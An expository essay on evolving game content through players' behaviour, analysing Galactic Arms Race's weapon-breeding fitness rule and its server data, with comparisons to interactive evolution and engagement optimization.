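# Selection by use in games whose content evolves, from Galactic Arms Race and Petalz to engagement optimization

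## What it means to select by use

In Galactic Arms Race, an online space shooter released in June 2009 by a mostly student team at the University of Central Florida, the guns that players fire most are the most likely to become parents of the guns they find later. *Automatic Content Generation in the Galactic Arms Race Video Game* (Hastings, Guha and Stanley, 2009) describes a player who often fired a gun with a wide spread and later found new guns that were variations on it. Another spread gun in the same player's game shot two slow projectiles on the outside and a fast one down the middle. Its descendants exaggerated that difference in speed and had more colors. The player was never asked to rate a weapon and did not need to know that the game was breeding them.

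Selection by use means choosing which items reproduce or spread based on what people do with them (fire, keep, display, buy, share), without asking people to judge them. In explicit selection, a person knowingly picks, ranks or rates items to steer what comes next. Explicit selection came first. Its main weakness is that people get tired, and selection by use was a response to that.

### Breeding with a person in the loop

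*Search-Based Procedural Content Generation* (Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2011) describes an evolutionary algorithm as a repeated process that scores a population of candidates, discards the worst and replaces them with altered copies of the best. Variation comes from random changes to the copies (mutation) and from mixing two parents (recombination). Selection works through fitness, the score that sets a candidate's chance of becoming a parent. Inheritance means that offspring resemble their parents, and without it picking good parents achieves nothing. The paper gives the example of a maze stored as a seed for a random number generator. Neighboring seeds produce unrelated mazes, so a search through seeds does no better than chance, however good the scoring is.

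A program usually computes the fitness, for instance by counting the paths to a maze's exit. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a handsome picture or a satisfying gun, so interactive evolution has a person judge the candidates instead. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) traces the approach to the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose Biomorphs of 1986 were branching line drawings with genes for the number and angles of their branches. Dawkins picked a drawing, the program mutated its genes and drew the offspring, and repeated rounds produced insect-like figures. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013), most later systems also show a panel of candidates, perhaps three rows by four, from which the user picks the next parents.

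Takagi's 2001 survey of interactive evolution covered about 250 papers, on subjects from music to the fitting of hearing aids. One line of work used the method to breed lighting for computer-generated scenes. It helped people with little lighting skill but did not significantly help experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could produce it faster by hand. Interactive evolution seems to be most useful to people who can recognize a good result but could not have built it, a group that includes most players of most games.

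### A genome made of functions

The weapons, flowers and pictures in the best-known cases share one kind of genome, the compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. Stanley proposed it in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* as a way to produce the regular patterns of living things without simulating their growth. A CPPN is a small neural network, a set of simple functions joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. It takes in a position and returns what belongs there. To paint a picture, a program runs the network once for every pixel.

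A simple network might have one input, x, which runs from −1 at the left edge of the picture to 1 at the right, and one output, the amount of red. Between them, a single node computes a bell curve, e^(−u²), where u is x times the weight of the connection. If the weight is 2, a pixel in the middle (x = 0) gets a value of 1, which is full red. The value falls to 0.37 halfway to either edge (x = ±0.5) and to about 0.02 at the edges. The picture is a soft vertical stripe whose left and right halves mirror each other because the bell curve is symmetric. Raising the weight to 4 narrows the stripe. Adding a second input for height, fed through a sine function into the same output, produces light and dark bands up the length of the picture.

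NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) is an algorithm that starts with small, simple networks and, over generations, changes their weights and adds nodes and connections. Broad features can settle early, and later mutations can elaborate on them. Offspring tend to look like their parents, as inheritance requires, because changing a weight often alters a pattern only slightly. Adding a node occasionally produces something quite new. In Galactic Arms Race, the network takes in each particle's position relative to the ship and its distance from the ship, and returns the particle's velocity and color for that frame of animation. The same method can therefore produce patterns such as stripes and animations such as a stream of fire.

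### The tired user

Takagi puts the usual limit of an interactive search at 10 or 20 generations, after which the user tires of it. The population also has to be small, since a screen holds only so many pictures and a listener can remember only so many tunes. SBART, a picture-breeding program that Takagi describes, displays 20 images at a time, so even a user who lasts 20 generations will see only 400. An automated search, by contrast, can run for tens of thousands of generations.

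Takagi, in an earlier overview also titled *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, called fatigue the biggest remaining problem and listed several remedies, including coarser rating scales, which significantly reduced fatigue in tests, and programs that predict a user's ratings and sort the display to match. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues had the user pick only the best of a small subset of the population every few generations, which cut the number of evaluations tenfold.

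Other projects spread the work of rating over many people. *WebAL Comes of Age* (Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1994 web art project that used visitors' average rating as each image's fitness. Its successor ran for nearly 4,000 generations of ten images, on more than 115,000 page views. That is far more than one person could do, but each generation still took roughly 29 page views, and people had to come to the site to rate images.

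All of these schemes either ask people for fewer judgments or recruit more people to make them. Selection by use instead bases fitness on something people would do anyway, so it doesn't have to ask them for judgments. Hastings and colleagues argue that a game needs this because constantly asking players what they like would disrupt play.

### Where implicit evaluation fits

Togelius and colleagues sort the ways of scoring game content into three classes. Direct evaluation computes a score from the item's own features, such as a weapon's rate of fire. Simulation-based evaluation has an artificial agent play through the content. Interactive evaluation scores content using data from a human player during the game. The data can be explicit, such as questionnaire answers, or implicit, such as how often or how long a player uses an item, when the player quits, or how hard the player presses the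 buttons. They class Galactic Arms Race as "interactive, implicit and distributed", the last because everyone on a server contributes. This design was unusual at the time, as only two of the 14 clearly search-based projects in their survey took their scores from players.

Collecting explicit data can interrupt the game. Implicit data, they warn, is often noisy, inaccurate, coarse or late. The noise may not matter much. Takagi reports simulations, based on measured fluctuations in people's ratings, in which the inconsistency had little influence on the search. But this applies only to errors that fall in both directions. If a signal is consistently biased one way, collecting more of it will not help, and the content will evolve in the direction of the bias.

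Selection by use also requires that bad candidates do little harm, since players encounter candidates before anyone has vetted them. Togelius and colleagues distinguish necessary content, such as a dungeon that a player must cross, from optional content, such as one weapon among several. A player can ignore a bad gun and find another, but can't continue the game if a necessary dungeon is impassable.

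### What each signal costs and what it can reveal

A behavioral signal is a recorded action that a system treats as evidence of preference, and some actions are much more deliberate than others. The least deliberate is exposure, which means only that an item came before someone. By itself it reveals nothing about taste, though every other signal depends on it, because players can't fire a gun they have never encountered. Even exposure followed by refusal is hard to interpret, because a player may refuse an item without disliking it. Dropped weapons in Galactic Arms Race show a miniature preview of their fire, so a player can pass one by on sight. Hastings and colleagues suggest that players do this either because the gun looks worse than what they already have or because it looks much the same.

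Selecting by use requires no extra effort from players, who came to fire guns anyway, and it produces a great deal of data. It can show that an item served some purpose at that moment, but not which one. A player may fire a gun because it kills quickly, because it is pretty, or because nothing else on board will reach the enemy. Hastings and colleagues count this as an advantage because, if players care more for looks than for power, their firing will reflect that without the designers having to settle the question. That is a fair point, but the breeding then responds to all the reasons at once, including ones that have little to do with liking the gun.

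A ship in Galactic Arms Race has three weapon slots, and once they are full, a player who takes a new gun must drop an old one. Keeping a gun therefore shows that the player preferred it to a known alternative, whereas firing it may show only that it was at hand. This comparison is coarse because the player keeps the third-best gun as well as the best.

Buying and sharing take more commitment still. A buyer spends real or virtual money, and a person who publishes a picture risks a little reputation. These acts are rarer than shots fired, but each is better evidence that somebody valued the thing. The choice may also depend on other people, since a buyer may be thinking of a gift or a resale, and a sharer is thinking at least partly of the audience.

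Selection becomes explicit when the player chooses a parent. Togelius and colleagues describe a system for Subversion, a prototype game about cities, in which the user picks two parent buildings and gets a screen of 16 offspring. *PCG-Based Game Design Patterns* (Cook, Eladhari and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a distinct type of game, in which the player acts as a fitness function or filter, and gives Petalz, a game of breeding flowers, as an example. Having to attend to every screenful is a burden unless the breeding is itself the fun. But choosing a parent, unlike firing a gun, can express a hunch about where a line of descent might lead, as when a player breeds a dull building for one odd feature.

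Woolley and Stanley think people are unusually good at spotting such stepping stones, and they have some evidence. They evolved controllers for simulated robots in mazes full of misleading dead ends, and let a person step in now and then to choose which behaviors to build on. The combined search was three to four times as fast as one that automatically rewarded any new behavior, and eight to ten times as fast in clock time. A few deliberate choices can evidently do a lot to direct a search, at least when a person can take in the problem at a glance.

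Rating is the most deliberate signal and takes the most effort. The person has to turn an impression into a number and apply the same scale to every item, and Takagi notes that people's ratings of the same image or sound drift even when they try to be consistent. But ratings let people record how much they like something, and also that they dislike something they keep using, which can't be seen in a count of shots fired.

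Whether a signal is implicit depends on what the person knows and intends, which may not be clear from the recorded data. The weapons screen in Galactic Arms Race displays each gun's fitness and the number of shots fired from it. A player could work out how the game breeds new guns and fire one repeatedly just to get more like it. The server would record those shots the same way as shots fired in ordinary play.

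### Use as evidence and use as the goal

A designer can treat a count of shots or minutes as evidence of what players like and breed from it to please them, or treat the count as the thing to increase. The second approach is engagement optimization, which means choosing or changing content to raise use (time, returns, clicks, spending), whether or not users are more satisfied. Both approaches can run on the same data and even the same code, and they will often favor the same items, since people tend to go back to what they enjoy. They favor different items when something raises use without pleasing anyone. For example, if the system counts minutes, a level that takes an hour because its exit is hard to find will beat a better level that takes 20 minutes.

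From the start, Hastings and colleagues wrote of both satisfying users and keeping players "engaged longer", and they did not treat these as different aims. Do behavioral signals let people direct a far larger search than they could by rating, or does a system that relies on such signals come to optimize for use itself?

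## How Galactic Arms Race turns firing into selection

Galactic Arms Race evolves its weapons with content-generating NEAT (cgNEAT), an algorithm Hastings and colleagues wrote for the game. They called this kind of selection by use "collaborative content evolution" and wrote that no other published game did it at the time.

How much players can direct such a search depends on how the game converts firing into fitness. The formula in Galactic Arms Race measures something narrower than how much a player uses a gun, let alone how much they like it.

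### What evolves and what stays fixed

The guns are particle systems, a standard way of drawing fire, smoke and explosions as many small moving points. Programmers usually write the rules of motion by hand, but here a CPPN takes each particle's position and distance from the ship and outputs a velocity and a color. Position and velocity need only two numbers each because the game is played on a flat plane, and color needs three, for red, green and blue.

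Each frame's result moves the particle to a new position, which becomes the input for the next frame. If the sideways velocity is a sine function of distance, for instance, the particle swings left and right as it flies and traces a wave, without anyone having to write a rule for waves.

Hastings and colleagues illustrate the effect of mutation with three successive guns from one line of descent. The first, from the fourth generation, fired a blue, wavy stream. Its offspring had one more connection and different weights, and fired a tighter, yellow stream. The next mutation changed only weights and produced a gun that looked much like the first, but with a tighter pattern.

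Every gun fires the same number of particles per burst at the same strength, so evolution can't produce one that simply hits harder. It can change the pattern in which they fly. A wide, slow spray makes it easiest to shoot down enemy projectiles, while a narrow, fast stream works better against distant targets. A gun that is good at one tends to be worse at the other.

Fixing the strength also makes firing somewhat better evidence of taste, because no player has to use a dull gun to get more damage. One player disliked the restriction and wished for guns that were very hard to aim but did enormous damage, in the MetaFilter thread *The Galactic Arms Race* (2009), from the summer of the game's release.

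### From drop to parent

A new weapon appears when a player destroys an enemy station or a boss called a space blob. It floats in space and shows a miniature preview that behaves exactly as the full-sized gun will. It joins the breeding population only if a player takes it, and a player whose three slots are full has to drop another gun to do so. Only guns that players hold can become parents, so the dropped gun leaves the population.

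Players therefore select guns in two ways. Taking or refusing a gun determines whether it can breed at all, and firing it determines how often it breeds.

Unlike an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, cgNEAT never removes a candidate for a low score, and its population size depends on how many people are playing. A gun can have the lowest possible fitness for hours and remain a potential parent, as long as its owner keeps it. Guns enter and leave the population whenever players pick them up or drop them, so there are no rounds.

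The algorithm also omits the part of NEAT that protects new network structures by reducing their competition with different ones. Hastings and colleagues considered this unnecessary because differences in players' tastes should keep the guns varied.

The cgNEAT algorithm can cross two parents, but Galactic Arms Race breeds each new weapon by mutating a copy of a single parent, and it makes only one of each. On the Steam page for the later commercial version, the developers say that the algorithm creates new weapons that elaborate on popular ones rather than simply bringing the popular ones back. Hastings and colleagues stress that the game does not average players' preferences. If half the players love spread guns and the other half love guns that put up a wall of particles, the game can breed both kinds.

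In the single-player game, the population is the three guns on the player's ship. Hastings and colleagues concede that this makes the search "to some extent greedy", meaning that it builds on the current favorites and keeps few alternatives. They argue that it is still broader than a search with a population of three, because the player also judges many previews by taking or refusing them.

### The fitness rule

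While a player fires a gun, its fitness rises at a constant rate, and the fitness of every other gun on that ship falls at the same rate. Fitness stays between 1 and 1,000.

When a new weapon is due, the game chooses among three sources at random. It breeds from a current gun 80% of the time. Another 10% of the time it takes a gun from a pool that the designers evolved in advance, and in the remaining 10% it generates a random network with one to four hidden nodes. To pick the parent of a bred gun, it spins a roulette wheel on which each gun's slice is proportional to its fitness. A gun's chance of parenting the next drop is therefore

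0.8 × (the gun's fitness ÷ the total fitness of all guns in the population).

Suppose a solo player holds three evolved guns with fitness 600, 300 and 100, and fires the third until it gains 100 points. The other two lose 100 points each.

| | First gun | Second gun | Third gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness before | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Chance of parenting the next drop | 48% | 24% | 8% |
| Fitness after | 500 | 200 | 200 |
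| Chance of parenting the next drop | 44% | 18% | 18% |

The third gun's chance rises from 8% to about 18%. It would have risen only to about 15% if the other guns had kept their points.

Hastings and colleagues saw two problems with simply counting shots. Some guns, such as a wall gun that blocks incoming fire, need more shots to do their job, and people who play a great deal would have more influence than everyone else. The researchers intended the losses to keep guns that need a lot of firing from dominating and to let new favorites emerge quickly, and the upper limit to restrain the influence of long-standing players.

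### What the rule measures

Hastings and colleagues did not analyze the rule further, but some of its long-run behavior follows from their description. Suppose that a gun takes up a share p of the time its owner spends firing. For each unit of firing time, the gun gains a point if the player is firing it and loses a point if the player is firing something else. Its average change in fitness per unit of firing time is then

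p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is positive only if p is more than one half, so a gun's fitness tends to rise if it fires most of its owner's shots and to fall otherwise. Only one of a ship's three guns can fire more than half the shots, so at most one can gain fitness in the long run, and the other two fall toward the minimum.

A gun that accounts for 60% of the firing gains 0.2 points per unit, so it needs about 5,000 units to climb from the bottom of the scale to the top. A gun with 90% gains 0.8 and needs about 1,250. Both end up near 1,000, so a mild preference and a strong one eventually produce almost the same score.

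A shield gun, which surrounds the ship with particles, might get 20% of the firing. At that rate, it would lose 0.6 points per unit on average and fall from 600 to the minimum in about 1,000 units. The player may switch to it in every serious fight and refuse to trade it. But if another gun on the ship has reached 1,000, the shield gun's chance of parenting the next drop is less than a tenth of a percent, the same as for a gun the player never fires.

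For players who give no gun more than half of their firing, the rule mostly measures which gun they fired last. If a player repeatedly fires gun A for 40 units, gun B for 35 and gun C for 25, the fitness of all three tends to fall, so each stays near the minimum except for a brief rise when the player uses it. Once the pattern has settled, A has a fitness of 1 at the end of C's turn, B has 11 and C has 26. If a drop came at that moment, C would have a 55% chance of being its parent and A only 2%, even though the player fires A the most. Since destroying a station produces a drop, the rule would tend to favor whichever gun the player uses to finish off stations.

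The losses also don't fully remove the advantage of guns that need more firing. Suppose a player destroys equal numbers of enemies with two guns, but one misses a lot and takes three times as much firing per enemy. That gun gets 75% of the firing and climbs to 1,000, while the more efficient gun sinks to 1. The upper limit restricts the inaccurate gun's lead within that player's arsenal but doesn't eliminate it.

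The rule responds quickly when a player's preference changes. Hastings and colleagues don't give a newly collected gun's starting fitness. If it is 1 and the player fires only that gun, the gun will overtake an old favorite with a fitness of 1,000 after about 500 units of firing, because the favorite's fitness falls as fast as the new gun's rises.

These results assume that the game followed the published rule exactly, and there is a little evidence that it may not have. A player in the MetaFilter thread, citing the numbers on the weapons screen, described a ship as having a fixed total of fitness points, with each shot moving one point to the gun in use from one of the others. If the game picked the losing gun at random, the average change per shot would be p − (1 − p)/2, and a gun would need only a third of the firing to keep its fitness steady. A gun with 40% would gain fitness instead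 of losing it, while the shield gun with 20% would still lose fitness, but only a third as fast as under the published rule. This is one player's forum comment, and the journal paper is the better authority.

Other scoring rules would treat the shield gun differently. The University of Central Florida's research foundation holds a patent on the algorithm, according to Patent Arcade's *U.S. Pat. No. 11,007,441*. The patent, *Systems and methods for evolving content for computer games* (2021), covers several alternatives, including a score that rises for as long as a player keeps an item. Under that rule, a shield gun kept aboard for ten hours could score as well as the main gun beside it. But a gun could also score well because its owner had forgotten about it.

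### Sharing a server

In multiplayer mode, the population consists of the guns all players are holding, up to 96 on a full server of 32 players. If each player fires one gun most of the time, 32 guns eventually have a fitness near 1,000 and the other 64 have a fitness near 1. Each favorite then has about a 3.1% share of the roulette wheel and a 2.5% chance of being the parent of the next drop. The 64 secondary guns together have a chance of about 0.16%, or roughly one drop in 600.

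With the limit, selection resembles an election in which each player casts one vote for a favorite gun. This meets one of Hastings and colleagues' aims, because at any given moment a player with 200 hours counts for no more than one who has played just long enough to bring one gun to the limit. The patent also describes a version with no upper limit, in which the longer-term player's favorite could keep rising and take up much of the wheel.

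But the votes are not equal. A player who rotates through three guns, as in the example above, never has more than about 43 points on the wheel, while a player with a settled favorite can reach just over 1,000. People who enjoy variety, or who choose a gun to suit each fight, therefore have almost no influence on what the server breeds. And if all 32 players carry a shield gun as their second weapon, shield guns may be the most widely owned kind and still have hardly any offspring.

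Sharing also greatly reduces each player's control. A solo player with a settled favorite can expect almost 80% of drops to descend from it. On a full server that falls to 2.5%, and most of what the player finds will descend from other people's favorites. The player gains variety, including kinds of gun they might never have bred alone, but depends on others having similar tastes or good ideas.

Hastings and colleagues suggest that a shared population could also balance the game automatically. If a player finds a gun that gives an unfair advantage, that player will fire it a lot, and variants of it will become available to everyone else. Under the published rule, this would start slowly. On a full server, only about one drop in 40 would descend from the new gun, and a mutated copy may lack whatever made the original so strong. The process would speed up as more players adopted the gun's descendants,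 because their firing would also count toward selection.

### Where the designers still steer

Players do the selecting, but the designers choose where the search starts, what it can reach and what the game adds along the way. They give new players guns that shoot in a straight line, from what Hastings and colleagues call the starter pool, because many random guns are useless and a newcomer stuck with three of them would get a poor impression of the game. Starter guns gain fitness when players fire them, but they can't be parents. If the roulette wheel lands on one, the game instead supplies a gun from the designers' spawning pool, which also supplies 10% of drops directly.

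The designers' spawning pool therefore supplies more than 10% of drops as long as players hold starter guns. A solo player with only starter guns gets 90% of drops from the pool and 10% from random generation. If the player then has one starter gun with a fitness of 600 and two evolved guns with 200 each, the pool supplies 10% plus 60% of the remaining 80%, or 58%. Its share falls to 10% once the player has no starter guns left. On a shared server, a newcomer who fires only starter guns increases the pool's share of drops.

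The spawning pool and the random guns also bring back variety that the players' own choices might eliminate, which suits the game's purpose. According to *Galactic Arms Race* (2011), a description on a site for game developers, the goal was to keep supplying new and interesting guns rather than to find the best one, because players eventually tire even of the best.

A third collection, the archive pool, saves every gun that players have fired more than 800 times. Designers can study these guns, give them to computer-controlled enemies or put them into the spawning pool, which the patent compares to a hall of fame. Unlike fitness, the archive's count of shots never goes down. A shield gun that gets 20% of the firing will eventually pass 800 shots if its owner keeps playing, even if its fitness was at the minimum for most of that time. If the designers then add it to the spawning pool, the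 gun can return to the game even though the roulette wheel was very unlikely to select it. Shield guns were among those saved on the public server, although some of their owners may have fired them most of the time.

The patent adds a "recently-used pool" of guns from players who have just left, for use when few people are online. Without it, a server with two players would have only six potential parents for new guns.

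Designers influence the weapons most through the encoding, since players can only choose among patterns that the networks can express. Including more sine functions produces more repetition, and including more bell curves produces more symmetry. The program can also add constraints. When the game first came out, it pushed every projectile forward so that no gun could fire backward. The developers removed this push after further experiments showed that particles moving backward could form attractive patterns, such as hurricanes.

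Players in the MetaFilter thread disagreed about how tight the limits should be. One complained that there were already enough bad guns to be annoying, while another thought the developers should have set no limits and accepted the damage to the game.

A different kind of content would need its own encoding. Hastings and colleagues think that designing one for cars or houses could take considerable work, because someone would first have to understand the most important ways they vary. They also doubt that the method suits a game with a fixed story, where the player must have a particular weapon at a particular moment.

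### Editing a gun by hand

A year after the game came out, *Interactive Genetic Engineering of Evolved Video Game Content* (Hastings and Stanley, 2010) described an extension that let players change a gun's genome directly. They do this in the Weapons Lab, which they can visit only at space stations. The lab shows the gun's network as a three-dimensional graph beside a list of its connections, with arrows for raising or lowering each weight. Players can press an arrow, fire the gun and see the effect at once, without having to understand how the network works.

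Players can fine-tune a gun by changing the weights, but they can't add or remove connections or change the functions in the nodes. Edits therefore usually preserve a gun's general type. A spread gun remains a spread gun, though its particles may move quite differently. Hastings and Stanley chose this limit so that evolution would do the broad search and players would still need to explore the galaxy for new kinds of gun.

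Players also had to trade in guns they didn't want in exchange for edits. This gives even a bad gun some value and encourages players to keep hunting. It also makes a pickup weaker evidence of preference, because a player may take a gun only to trade it in. That should do little harm to the breeding, since a gun that nobody fires gains no fitness.

Once a player saves an edited gun, it enters the gene pool like any other, and its offspring can drop for players on the same server who have never opened the lab. Editing lets players influence the search more deliberately than firing does, because they can make a particular change without waiting for a lucky mutation.

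However, the lab doesn't change the fitness rule, so an edited gun's fitness still rises only if its owner uses it for most of their firing. A player who spent an evening perfecting a shield gun, then used it only a fifth of the time, would pass on very little of that work.

Hastings and Stanley presented the lab as a proof of concept before its public release, and illustrated it with two evolved guns and two edited versions of each. They hoped that editing would keep players engaged longer and make them willing to spend in-game currency on it. They acknowledged that exploring a network's weights could be rewarding or frustrating, and that they would need more testing and player feedback to find out which.

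## What players of Galactic Arms Race did, and what it shows

Hastings and colleagues first studied more than twenty people who each played the single-player version for at least an hour before the public release. They then recorded what players did on a public 32-player server at the university from June 2 to July 30, 2009. They have good evidence that the game produced varied weapons, much weaker evidence that the weapons followed players' tastes, and almost no evidence that evolution kept people playing.

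### Guns nobody had planned

Hastings and colleagues present the single-player results as pictures of six guns, with no counts of how often each kind appeared. Two of the guns, the wallmaker and the tunnelmaker, were new even to the designers. The wallmaker puts a wall of particles in front of the ship, and the tunnelmaker puts a line of particles along each side. Both are defensive, so a player could alternate one of them with a gun better suited to attack. Another gun, the corkscrew, fires a pattern that starts wide enough to block incoming shots and then narrows to concentrate its damage at a distance. The blue ladder fires a broad wave that can swing around asteroids.

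Boyer (2009), an outside commentator, was also impressed, and singled out the wallmaker and the tunnelmaker in *It's Thinking*. Boyer was judging from the developers' video, however, and had not yet properly tried the game.

Hastings and colleagues argue that these guns were not lucky accidents, because the player's preferences had shaped them. That is hard to accept for the tunnelmaker, which appeared in the second generation. In two rounds of mutation, a player could have influenced the choice of two parents at most, so the tunnelmaker's design must have come mostly from the encoding and the gun it started from. The wallmaker took 14 generations and the blue ladder took 42, so selection had more time to shape them. But nobody tested whether it did by breeding guns for 42 generations from randomly picked parents.

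### Two months on the public server

The server data are a snapshot taken on July 30, 2009.

| | Total | Average per account |
|---|---|---|
| Player accounts | 1,007 | |
| Weapons generated | 379,081 | 376 |
| Weapons picked up | 132,722 | 132 |
| Shots fired | 23,657,178 | 23,493 |
| Kills | 1,467,438 | 1,457 |
| Weapons fired over 800 times | 5,209 | 5 |

Many of these players came from the technology news site Slashdot, where Stanley, in *Experimental Video Game Evolves Its Own Content*, had presented the game as a possible model for generating content in online games. The rush of players caused a database error that lost 236 further accounts. These players were not a cross-section of people who play shooters, since people who come to see guns evolve are probably keener than most to try new ones.

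The 379,081 weapons that Hastings and colleagues call evolved include guns from the designers' pool and guns with random networks. Based on the game's published odds, at most 80% of the total, or about 303,000, had a parent that a player was holding.

Players picked up 35% of the weapons. Hastings and colleagues take this as a sign that players were judging the previews and that about a third of the guns were attractive enough to take. The first conclusion seems right, since players didn't take everything. The second is less certain because players could sell guns for credits and may have taken some for the money.

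Players usually tried a gun only briefly after picking it up. The average gun they took fired 178 shots, which is about 11 kills at the server's average of 16 shots per kill, and only 4% fired more than 800. How much a player fired a gun is therefore better evidence of whether they wanted it than the fact that they picked it up.

### How much larger the search was

A user of a typical picture breeder picks one or two parents from each screen and tires after 10 or 20 screens, making between 10 and 40 choices in total. The average player of Galactic Arms Race had about 376 chances to take or refuse a gun, roughly ten times the upper figure, and gave further evidence of their preferences each time they fired one.

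The difference is smaller per person, since a patient user of a picture breeder might see 400 pictures, slightly more than the 376 guns per player. Rating that many guns at five seconds each would take only about half an hour. Usage made possible a search in which a thousand people did this much judging in about two months, without being asked to. The web art project that bred images from visitors' ratings went through about 40,000 images in its whole run, roughly a tenth as many candidates as the game.

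Players also differed widely from the average. The server generated about one weapon for every four kills. One player killed 10,325 aliens, which at that rate would have produced about 2,700 weapons, while 274 accounts never got past level 20 and presumably saw far fewer than 376. Players also may not have looked closely at weapons that appeared in the middle of a fight.

The search was much broader than it was deep. The longest line of descent had 98 generations, far more than one user could manage before tiring, but the average was 16, which is normal for a single person. That average seems to cover about 3,200 guns, roughly three per account, so it probably describes the guns players held on the day of the snapshot.

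### Fads and player-versus-player fights

Hastings and colleagues picked out nine styles of gun that became popular. They illustrate each with three examples from the server's archives.

| Style | Pattern | Generations of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | Very wide triple shot | 2, 3, 5 |
| Goop | Slow clouds that work as mines | 6, 7, 13 |
| Multispeed | Fast center shot, slower outer shots | 4, 7, 12 |
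| Plasma | Chaotic bursts that are hard to dodge | 11, 12, 18 |
| Shield | Particles all around the ship | 9, 17, 38 |
| Spread | Tight stream that widens with distance | 3, 3, 4 |
| Squiggle | Curving lines in several colors | 21, 22, 36 |
| Vortex | Spinning pattern like a cyclone | 3, 50, 51 |
| Wall | Barrier in front of the ship | 9, 13, 27 |

This is the best evidence for variety. The styles differ in what they are good for and how they look, and players had fired most of the examples at least 800 times. Guns of the same style did not always share an ancestor, so separate lines sometimes arrived at similar patterns. Players may have wanted the same things in different places, or the networks may produce some patterns more easily than others.

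According to Hastings and colleagues, styles became popular for a time and then gave way to new ones, like fashions. This would fit the game's aim of supplying new guns rather than finding the best one, but they give no figures for any style's share of the guns over time. A style might also have faded because its few enthusiasts logged off, not because they tired of it, since only guns held by online players could breed.

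Players favored somewhat different guns when they fought each other. The server saved the 1,662 guns that had killed another player. These were as varied as the rest, but one kind was much more common among them. It shot a particle that stopped at a fixed distance and stayed there as a hazard for anyone who flew into it.

Players evidently chose guns to suit the fight. Breeding was unlikely to produce guns suited to different kinds of fight, because all the guns on the server shared one population and only 9,038 kills, or 0.6% of the total, were of other players. Most of the firing that determined fitness was probably aimed at computer-controlled aliens and pirates. These were fairly easy to beat, as players made about 38 kills for every death.

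### Whether usage balanced the game

Hastings and colleagues claim that a shared population balances itself automatically, and they compare this to arms races in nature, in which opposing powers keep catching up with each other.

They did not test the claim, and the server data don't show whether it is true. One player made 1,147 of the 9,038 player-versus-player kills, or 13%, more than 100 times the average per account. Skill, hours played or a better ship could explain that as easily as a superior gun. A proper test would track an unusually strong gun to see whether its owner's advantage shrank as other players found its descendants.

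Even if the advantage did shrink, the game might not be balanced in the way designers usually want. Giving everyone a version of the strongest gun makes the players more equal, but it also makes the other guns pointless. In nature, a predator's speed can favor prey that hide, and guns that counter the dominant one could spread in a similar way if they appeared and players used them enough for them to breed. The fixed strength of the guns probably did more than evolution to prevent overpowered ones.

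### The straight-shooting control

Hastings and colleagues infer that players preferred evolved guns by comparing them with the starter guns, which they describe as an experimental control. Starter guns accounted for 22,935 kills, about 1.5% of the total, and for 70 of the 1,641 guns (4%) held by players above level 50. (The 1,641 guns are exactly three for each of the 547 accounts above level 40, so the real cutoff may have been 40.)

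Players abandoned the starter guns quickly. Each account averaged about 23 kills with them, and players picked up a new gun about once every 11 kills. If beginners picked up guns at the same rate, they stopped using the starter guns after collecting about two new ones.

But even players with no preference would have ended up with few starter guns. If a player took new guns regardless of quality and put each one in a random slot, a given starter gun would have less than a 2% chance of still being on the ship after ten pickups. The average player made 132 pickups.

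Hastings and colleagues have a good reply to this. Players could get starter guns back at any time by trading in evolved ones, and the game even paid them a few credits to do it. If players had wanted a plain, straight gun, they could have had three. So the low figures do show that most players wanted something else.

These results don't show that players wanted guns bred from other players' favorites. Starter guns only shoot straight, so players might have preferred nearly any gun with a wider or more interesting pattern, including one that a designer had drawn by hand. The "evolved" group also includes the pool guns and the random ones, so a player who liked the designers' guns and ignored everything the server bred would have counted as preferring evolved guns.

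### Whether the breeding followed taste

In *Evolving the Shooter* (Fleming, 2010), an interview in a trade magazine, Stanley says the algorithm identifies the weapons people like by tracking which ones they fire most. If that is right, players should have liked the bred guns more than guns the server had not bred.

About one drop in ten was a random gun, or roughly 38,000 over the two months. Hastings and colleagues could have compared how often players took and kept these guns with how often they took and kept the bred ones, and checked whether the gap widened as the breeding went on. They report only the overall pickup rate of 35%.

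The average of 16 generations offers an indirect test. Going back through a gun's ancestors, each step has at least a 20% chance of reaching a gun with no parent on the server, either a pool gun or a random one, if players treat all guns alike. The average line of descent would then be at most

0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 generations.

The actual figure is four times as high, which suggests that players' choices affected which guns had descendants. But avoiding duds, such as guns that fire very slowly or straight to the left, could account for the whole effect. If players refused every random gun and otherwise had no preference, the expected average would rise to 8. It would reach 16 if the pool guns' counts also included an average of eight generations bred by the designers before the guns entered the game. Hastings and colleagues don't say how they counted those generations.

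Players' experiences varied. In the MetaFilter thread, from the middle of the recording period, one player reported that sticking to a spread gun and destroying stations produced variations on that gun. Another settled on a gun with a bit of spread, but found that everything afterward seemed equivalent or worse. A third couldn't stand guns whose shots moved in waves, though squiggle guns were popular enough on the server to count as one of the nine styles.

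Docprof, in *Capsule Review*, describes a similar disappointment. Most of the generated guns were pretty but not useful in combat, and after half an hour the reviewer realized they had stopped switching guns, then lost interest in the game. Before the reviewer lost interest, the game would have recorded constant use of one gun, which under the fitness rule is indistinguishable from devotion to that gun. These are only a few people's accounts, but they show that players can keep using a gun because they lack good alternatives.

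### Whether it kept people playing

About 73% of accounts passed level 20, which Hastings and colleagues say takes at least two or three hours, and 89 accounts were above level 180. This is a respectable result for a free game from a university. It shows that evolving weapons didn't drive most registered players away, and that people could enjoy a game in which an algorithm generated nearly all the guns.

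It can't show that players stayed because of the evolution. The game also had levels to gain, missions to complete and money to spend on the ship, and other games hold players with those alone. In *Mento's May Madness More*, a player's account of the later commercial version, Mento calls the game too bare but addictive, and attributes much of its appeal to loot and rising numbers. The game was downloaded more than 8,500 times, so the 1,007 accounts also leave out most of the people who downloaded it. Some of them will have played alone or on other servers, and some may have given up.

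Hastings and colleagues acknowledged that they needed better tests and proposed several. A developer could release one version of the game with evolved content and another with a fixed set made by hand, or a hidden setting within one game could assign each player to one kind of content or the other. Either experiment would show whether evolution kept people playing longer, as long as the handmade guns were good.

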